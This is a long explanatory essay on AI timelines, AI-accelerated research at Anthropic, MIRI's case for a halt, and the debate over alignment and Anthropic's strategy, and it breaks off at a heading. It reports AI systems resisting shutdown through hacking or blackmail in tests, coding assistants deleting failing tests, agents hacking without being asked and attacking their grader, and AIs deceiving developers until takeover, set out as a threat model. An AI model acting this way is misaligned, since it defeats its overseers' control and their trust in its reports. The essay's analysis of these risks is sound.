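Whether 70–90% is a good score depends on what goes into it. The blog Second Thoughts objected that an earlier score of 65% mostly reflected measures such as test results and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's contribution to research speed was then only 17% of what the group had predicted. A reply on the blog pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction, which suggests that customers find the systems useful. But an intelligence explosion depends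 much more on research speed than on revenue.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on research speed came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

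METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though it was very unsure of this number. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and METR saw signs that AI would soon do more of the work by itself. Such help is an early form of recursive self-improvement, with people still in charge.

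The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because researchers who write code quickly still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that a 50% rise in productivity might make algorithms improve only 15% faster.

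METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The underlying tests use easily checked tasks, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved at less tidy work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle easily checked software tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle in METR's standard set. Progress may also have been unusually slow in METR's earlier comparison period. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it might give others "a road map", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

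Kokotajlo's group changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the forecast five months ahead of the scenario. The figure covers gains from computing power as well as software, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenBrain's 1.5. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

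All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They mean an AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at almost everything before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of their full model gave February 2027.

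METR's report is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence for any particular month. At the low end of METR's range, AI's share of the acceleration would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At the high end, even the group's new dates might be too late.

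### Older forecasts and slower ones

Vinge's thirty-year forecast passed its date in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but his wider range, from 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 could also still prove right. It seemed extreme for most of the time he held it, and is now later than some leading forecasts.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the most careful estimate from effective altruists in a 2020 report based on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons that ranged from the computation one human brain does while growing up to all the computation in the history of evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

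Yudkowsky thought this method was hopeless, because an AI might use computing power in a completely different way from a brain. He also refused to replace Cotra's date with his own, because he feared that turning his intuitions into probabilities for particular years would make them worse. His case for alignment doesn't depend on a date, but without one his views on timing are hard to test.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026) that July, Toby Ord described fourteen common mistakes about timelines. He warned against treating uncertainty as permission to choose whichever date suits you, and against acting as if one date were certain. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science, but he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

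Ord also expects a delay after superintelligence. He compared a newly trained system to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run Apple. The system might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to learn what senior people know, because some experience comes only from living through events.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on this kind of delay in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, had made a similar point in January when he spoke of the real world's enormous inertia, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine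 mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and most companies, but weaker for AI research. An AI company can give its own researchers a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Slow institutions might therefore do little to prevent an intelligence explosion in 2027, though they could give people more time before AI took control of factories and armies.

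The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he said he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil, whose estimates of research returns appear on both sides of the dispute over the Singularity, gave a much later date. He saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

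| Forecaster | When they made the forecast | What they expected | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Kurzweil | By 2005 | Human-level AI; the Singularity | 2029; 2045 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Kokotajlo's group | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
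| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

These forecasters are predicting different events, so someone could agree with Kokotajlo's group that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027 and with Erdil that it won't do every other job until 2040. But Erdil and Kokotajlo's group still disagree about the intelligence explosion itself, since Erdil thinks AI will probably not surpass every human expert before 2029.

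### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a recommendation and assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, so the later date does not mean that the group had changed its forecast.

In the plan, the United States and China agree to avoid an intelligence explosion and to check that the other does too. Other countries with large AI projects or important chip factories join later. Companies publish their research methods, so outsiders can inspect their safety work and competitors can catch up. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of 80,000 Hours that he thinks this is practical because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments can find.

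A long pause is risky because companies would keep building data centres, and if the agreement collapsed after several years, they could race much faster than before. The plan therefore requires countries to destroy the new data centres if that happens.

Life would still change very fast. In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI development once AI matches top human experts, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone receives a share of the new wealth. The countries use the time to work on alignment, and they can extend the pause if they haven't solved it.

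Kokotajlo and his co-authors think there is a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, so the chance that the world follows the plan and survives is roughly 4–17%. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse and that, under current conditions, AI is more likely than not to turn against humanity.

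Semafor reported that accelerationists dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A reader who accepted the danger objected below the group's announcement that if politicians came to believe AI was this powerful, they would probably take over the companies instead of leaving them in private hands. In the Axios article *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo conceded that his audience might not listen, but he thought it was still worth saying what would be good.

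### What depends on the date

Dates matter most to effective altruists who are choosing careers and grants. Suppose a quick project will do 1 unit of good regardless of when AGI arrives, and a slower one will do 3 units but only if AGI arrives after 2035. The slower project is better if the chance of AGI arriving after 2035 is more than one in three. That chance is well above one in three on Ord's median, but probably below it on the November forecast from Kokotajlo's group.

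Ord proposes that people specialise. Some should prepare for AI arriving next year, when the world would be least ready, and others should build institutions and research fields that need a decade to mature. A movement can hedge this way even though one person usually can't. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start work now on devices for verifying an agreement, and policy experts to work on limits such as reserving 80% of computing power for customers.

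Rationalists who work on alignment have to choose a method that can succeed before AGI arrives. Researchers can't develop a deep new theory of minds in a year, so anyone who expects AGI in 2027 has to rely on AI to do much of the alignment research or try to stop AGI development. Kokotajlo thinks honest AI systems of roughly human ability might be able to finish that research, but he thinks a few months would not be enough and isn't sure that even a decade would be. MIRI is much more doubtful that such systems could do it.

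For longtermists the date changes little in principle, because a few decades are a tiny part of the future they care about. But an early date affects their plans, because it leaves less time to make that future go well and makes slow projects such as reforming political institutions less useful.

Kurzweil has a more personal reason to care about the dates. He was born in 1948, so he would be 84 when he expects medicine to catch up with ageing and 97 at the Singularity. A ten-year delay could deprive him of the much longer life he hopes for.

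## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the dispute over alignment

In September 2025, five months after AI 2027 appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book was on the *New York Times* bestseller list within three weeks. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will kill literally every human being. Their argument doesn't depend on a date, so it applies equally whether superintelligence is expected in 2027 or 2040.

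On 1 April 2022, in a post that looked like an April Fools' joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). By 2025, he and Soares were asking governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Many of their critics also fear AI, but think alignment is easier or a halt less practical.

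### Four premises

The first premise is that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. A modern AI consists of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the system's scores. Developers choose the training method and the data, but nobody decides what each number does, and researchers can explain only a little of how the trained system works.

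Training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. MIRI's *The Problem* compares this with evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than the goal of having many descendants. That taste helped them survive when food was scarce and now leads them to eat junk food. An AI might similarly learn a goal that produces helpful answers during training but different behaviour once the AI has more options. MIRI therefore distinguishes choosing the right goal, or outer alignment, from getting a chosen goal into the machine, or inner alignment. Bostrom's machine that turned the solar system into a calculator had the goal people gave it, but the goal was badly chosen. MIRI thinks developers can't yet reliably give a superintelligence the goal they choose, whether good or bad.

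The second premise is what Bostrom (2012) called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person could become very good at making cubes, and another mind could use the same skills to make cubes for their own sake. This second mind could also get full marks in an ethics exam, because knowing what people value doesn't require sharing their values. The thesis contradicts Yudkowsky's teenage belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would do what was right.

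An EA Forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects that people often go from saying such a mind is possible to saying it is likely. The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that it is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states it as the claim that at least one such agent could exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it doesn't establish how hard any particular goal is to instil. The prediction of disaster therefore depends much more on the premise about training. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect an AI trained on human writing and feedback to end up with fairly human goals.

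The third premise is that most goals give an AI reasons to acquire resources and resist change. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. A chess program captures pieces because doing so helps it win, without hating its opponent. An AI with almost any long-term goal will likewise achieve more of it with more energy and computing power, and less if someone switches it off. If people replace its goal with a better one, the old goal will probably go unmet, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. This would make a mistake in training very hard to correct.

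People could then die as a side effect, because the AI could use the land, energy and materials they need. People could also threaten the AI by building a rival. Some economists' arguments suggest that a superintelligence would gain more by trading with people, since even a much weaker partner can be worth trading with. MIRI answers that people stopped using horses once cars did the work better, and many surplus horses were made into glue.

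The last premise is that the first attempt to align a superintelligence must succeed. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that researchers can safely test an AI only before it is able to kill everyone, but its alignment has to hold afterwards. They compare this with making a colleague, Bob, mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a good dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

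Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a first attempt can succeed. Engineers have landed space probes without being able to rehearse in the real conditions, but they had a very good theory of how those conditions worked. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have no comparable theory. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene soon.

### The proposed halt

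Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence because they don't expect anyone to solve alignment in time. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) sets out the proposal in detail, with a draft treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later.

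The treaty works mainly by controlling hardware, because software is easy to copy and hide. Most advanced AI chips depend on three companies: NVIDIA designs them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC uses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets these limits:

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^22 operations | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
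| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 operations to train, over ten times the maximum. Sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might have, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors from both countries would be present during monitored training and could visit suspected sites at short notice.

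Limits on computing power would soon become too loose if training methods kept improving. If researchers found a way each year to train an equally capable AI with a third of the computing power needed the year before, then after a little over two years someone could train a system as capable as GPT-4 without breaking the limit. MIRI would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training and better chips, while permitting narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis.

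If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would allow narrowly targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. MIRI argues countries that understood the danger might attack even without a treaty, and that agreed rules and inspections would make war less likely. But the countries would need to trust the evidence behind any accusation, since a mistaken strike could start a war.

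MIRI's treaty differs from Plan A, the proposal by Kokotajlo's group, in more than length. Plan A has companies publish their research methods, while MIRI wants to keep such methods from spreading because someone could use them to build a dangerous system with fewer chips. Plan A also lets AI reach the level of top human experts before the long pause, while MIRI would stop AI at a much lower level.

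### Whether gradual progress gives people more than one try

Clara Collier, a writer at the magazine *Asterisk*, rejects the premise about the first attempt in *More Was Possible*. She argues that the premise requires a sudden jump from weak AI to superintelligence, and that slow progress would let people learn from several meaningfully different attempts. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that a sudden jump isn't central to the book's case.

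The same dispute arose in the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*. A defender of MIRI imagined a city raising a dragon, and argued that it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. The citizens can practise on it while it is small, but one day it will be able to burn the city, and what they have learned will have to work the first time. A critic replied that a change of conditions doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

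The defender then supposed that two dozen things change between the AI systems people can safely test and those they can't. Researchers might see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, leaving six surprises. If each surprise has a 10% chance of defeating their safety methods, the methods have about a 53% chance of withstanding all six. At 50% each, that chance falls below 2%. Nobody knows how many surprises there would be or how dangerous each one is, so this calculation doesn't settle the argument.

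The critic thought the most worrying change is that an AI might behave well only until it could take over. But an AI would probably be able to deceive its developers before it could take over the world, and they could use that time to study deceptive systems and learn how to prevent the deception. The critic saw no reason why methods that had worked until then would suddenly fail when a takeover became possible. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggested that an AI might attempt a takeover with even a 10% chance of success because it expected stronger AIs to replace it. A failed attempt would warn everyone.

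Paul Christiano, whose view of a gradual intelligence explosion came up in the debate with Hanson, accepts that people have only one chance at the critical moment, but thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky and Soares also think such work is useful, but far from sufficient. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones.

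### AI that helps with alignment

MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and a much stronger superintelligence. In a passage that Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill describes a series of small steps in which people align an AI slightly below human level, use its labour to align the next one, and so on. He rejects the premise that researchers must make one leap with the knowledge they have now.

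Such a chain has to be very reliable. If there are ten steps and each has a 99% chance of succeeding, the whole chain has about a 90% chance. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 60%. But people could repair mistakes in the early steps, so only the later ones would need such high reliability. MIRI objects that it is unsafe to rely on an AI for alignment research without already knowing that it is aligned, because researchers might be unable to tell a real solution from a plausible one that leaves the AI unconstrained.

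How long AI stays at roughly human level also matters. The critic in the LessWrong debate estimated that three years at that level would make a takeover about a third as likely. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI does all AI research, software alone will bring three to five years' worth of progress in one year, and he sees a 10–20% chance of a much larger intelligence explosion. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which makes a long period at human level less likely, since three years' work at the old speed would take about eighteen months.

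MacAskill also doubts that a misaligned AI would always try to take everything. Some AIs might be risk-averse and prefer a secure share of the world's resources to a gamble on getting all of them. People could offer such an AI a deal. This argument rejects part of the premise about resources, but a deal works only if the AI keeps its promises and believes that people will keep theirs. In his review, MacAskill agreed that we might not be able to make such deals, but thought the right response was to make sure we can. Zvi, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found it hard to see why a superintelligence would accept what he considered a pitiful offer.

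### What AI systems have done so far

Researchers at Anthropic and at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, have seen AI systems resort to hacking or blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) adds that the systems were not yet capable enough to succeed. Coding assistants have sometimes deleted a test that their program failed instead of fixing the program. This fits the premise that training can reward something slightly different from what developers want.

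In *Book Review*, a reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter republished the review in 2026, the reviewer added that a new Anthropic experiment might be a sign that this happens. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When a good grade would lead to punishment, they gave one only 3% of the time. The models apparently let concern about someone else's punishment override the task. The experiment is much stronger evidence that AI systems acquire goals nobody assigned them than that those goals will be hostile.

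These experiments also support the other side, because researchers found the behaviour in systems too weak to do serious harm. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect AI to advance very quickly from "village idiot" to Einstein. Zvi considers the years between those levels a major source of hope. He still agrees with most of the book, and in his *Book Review* he would only add "probably" before "dies".

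Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour because a misaligned AI may be pretending. Suppose you think an AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. An aligned AI would pass a test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one that is good at pretending would pass 90% of the time. If the AI passes, you should raise your estimate that it is aligned only to about 52%. If a misaligned AI is bad at pretending and would pass only 30% of the time, the same result should raise your estimate to about 77%. Tests can therefore be quite informative about today's weaker systems, but they become less informative as AI gets better at deception.

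This makes it hard to say what evidence would prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Demanding evidence from an actual takeover would be unfair, but people who share Yudkowsky's fears could say in advance which results on weaker systems would make them less worried.

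### MacAskill's alternative to a halt

In the EA Forum discussion of Bensinger's reply, MacAskill described an alternative view on which the risk of an AI takeover is perhaps 1–40%. Elsewhere, he has estimated it at 1–10%. He wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that combines technical research, regulation and ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He worries that people who think a decades-long ban is the only solution will give up because such a ban is so unlikely. He had recently tried to persuade a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that a dumb idea.

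MacAskill also warned that a badly designed halt could make things worse. If only the leading developers stopped, others could catch up, and more companies would be racing when work resumed. MIRI's proposed treaty is meant to prevent this by restricting chips and eventually including every country, but those are the hardest parts to achieve.

Both strategies can make sense given their supporters' assumptions. In this example, a halt has a 2% chance of happening, while people can certainly carry out the smaller measures.

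| | Risk with no action | Risk after smaller measures | Risk after a halt | Expected reduction: smaller measures | Expected reduction: trying for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is fairly hard | 30% | 25% | 5% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Alignment is extremely hard | 95% | 94.5% | 20% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

Tracking AI chips would help governments enforce either modest regulation or a complete halt, so people can support it without choosing between them. Bensinger initially thought MacAskill opposed such monitoring and wanted governments to let the race continue. MacAskill replied that he had worded his review poorly, and that the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks the risk is higher than MacAskill does, but agreed with him that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't justified their near-certainty.

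But MacAskill and MIRI disagree about speed. MacAskill is unsure whether AI development should speed up or slow down now, but leans slightly towards speeding up. He thinks an intelligence explosion that began sooner would be slower and easier to manage because less computing power would be available, and that society would recognise the danger earlier. Once the explosion begins, he wants to slow it down. In MIRI's view, speeding up now would mean rushing towards the point at which a mistake becomes fatal.

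The dispute was also about how to talk to the public. Zack Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, criticised the book for presenting doom as a foregone conclusion. Scott Alexander observes in *Book Review* that moderates want to keep good relations with companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages. Each side believes its own message and also thinks it will work better.

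### Better Futures and Kurzweil's merger

Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to ensure that humanity survives. In the 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that improving the future we get if we survive may matter as much as preventing extinction. He expects people to waste much of the future's potential even if they solve alignment.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes how this could happen. Whoever controls a superintelligence might seize power over everyone else. People might also deny rights to digital minds that deserve them, or divide up the resources of space unfairly. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in his favourable review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even a superintelligence that obeys its owners would be extremely destabilising at best.

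To judge when improving the future matters more than ensuring that we survive, we can multiply our chance of survival by how good the future would be if we did survive. Extinction counts as zero and the best achievable future as 100%.

| Chance of survival | Quality if we survive | Expected value | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making quality ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 1 point | 81 points |
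| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5 points | 2.5 points |

The lower of the two percentages shows which problem is bigger. Someone who thinks we will probably survive but make poor use of the future should agree with MacAskill, while someone with Yudkowsky's p(doom) should work on survival first. But the calculation measures only the size of each problem, and it may be easier to prevent one known disaster than to make a civilisation wiser for millions of years. The two aims can also conflict, because putting all AI development under one authority might reduce the risk of an AI takeover but make it easier for a few people to seize power.

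Kurzweil hopes people will merge with AI, which would mean they didn't have to control a separate species of mind. But they would still have to solve much of the alignment problem first, unless their new abilities grew slowly enough for each person to stay in charge of them. If the merger expanded human intelligence a millionfold, as he predicts, almost all of the thinking would take place in the artificial part. If that part had its own goals, connecting it to a human brain might give it an easy way to influence the person.

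### What people were willing to sign

Three public statements show how far agreement about the danger extended to agreement about what to do.

| Statement | What it called for | Some who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
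| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The pause letter called for a six-month pause to develop safety rules and outside oversight, but the pause never happened. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and Kurzweil refused because he thought a delay would do more harm than good.

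The one-sentence extinction statement brought together the widest range of AI leaders, partly because it didn't call for a halt to AI development. People with very different views of the risk could sign it. In the estimates Amadori and colleagues collected, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, including deliberate misuse, and Hinton put it at 50%. A company head who accepted such odds could still believe that a careful company should stay at the forefront of AI development.

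The 2025 statement asked for much more. Its signatories ranged from Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, so concern about superintelligence crossed party lines. Its requirement for public support addressed Häggström's complaint that nobody had consented to the gamble. But the statement did not specify how to enforce a ban, while enforcement is the most detailed and most controversial part of MIRI's treaty. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had endorsed the warning about extinction, did not sign. Amodei was among them, though he called for a slowdown himself in 2026.

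## Anthropic from its founding to its 2026 call for a slowdown

Dario Amodei thinks superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and he runs one of the companies closest to building it. He and his co-founders started Anthropic in 2021 because they thought the people who worry most about AI should be among those who develop it. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because they think nobody should develop it. By September 2026, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic was saying publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down.

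### From DeepMind to Anthropic

DeepMind grew out of these circles before Anthropic did. Shane Legg, one of its co-founders, had won a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch for his work on machine intelligence. He and Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's annual conference in 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn both put money into DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

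Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly to guard against the danger Musk saw in AI. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and he cared more about influencing OpenAI's approach to safety than about the research the grant would fund. Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and later married Amodei's sister Daniela.

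The Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and announced Anthropic the next year. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 Anthropic raised about $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire and effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

Many of Anthropic's staff have ties to effective altruism. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, explained in a 2019 post why he identified as an effective altruist. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's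 superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as does Joe Carlsmith, who took part in the search that produced the name "longtermism".

Amodei nevertheless says he isn't part of the movement, as The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports, and his sister has distanced herself from it too. They may be sincere, since people can give away money and worry about AI without joining a movement. Anthropic still found much of its early money and staff among effective altruists.

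### The argument for building

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of Anthropic's existence. Amodei starts from the premise that developers can change the size of the risk. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people keep control of it depends on how carefully its developers train and inspect it. He argues that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so the others would carry on if one careful company stayed out. If it takes part, it can publish its safety methods and give its competitors a reason to copy them.

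Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have told them.

Critics usually reply that a strong new competitor makes everyone go faster. Amodei partly concedes this, because he thinks the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, and leading also speeds up the field. Suppose safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, as in one of Bostrom's examples. If Anthropic's influence cuts the risk by another 10%, bringing superintelligence forward by one year would cancel the benefit. If its influence halves the risk, Anthropic could bring superintelligence forward by about six and a half years before doing net harm. Nobody knows how much Anthropic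 reduces the risk or how far it brings superintelligence forward, because no one can observe what the industry would have been like without it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the bargain is a bad one. He believes that by racing, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for what it is trying to build.

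Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has pressed Amodei on the company's conduct. His complaints, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on faster AI research. He also objects that Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show the risk was acceptable. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

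Calvin's list also includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later essay, in which he wrote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If he is right, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

### Coxon's resignation

According to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was still warning against "doomerism" in January 2026 and saying that others would build powerful AI regardless. In July he signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from staff at the leading AI companies. The other signatories included his co-founder Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories said the world might need the option of buying time to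 deal with new risks, and warned that any company that tried to do so alone would face competitive pressure.

That summer OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face hack without being asked, and they tried to break into the program that was grading them. In late August the safety researcher Joe Benton left Anthropic to work on independent evaluations. He said AI companies were underinvesting in safety, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

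On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon thought the American companies could agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

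His announcement drew more than 125 million views. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating its technology. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He warned about where competitive pressure would lead, and said executives and senior researchers expressed their fears more openly in private than in the press.

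Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce. Stanciuc (2026) reported the exchange the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

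### Amodei's three steps
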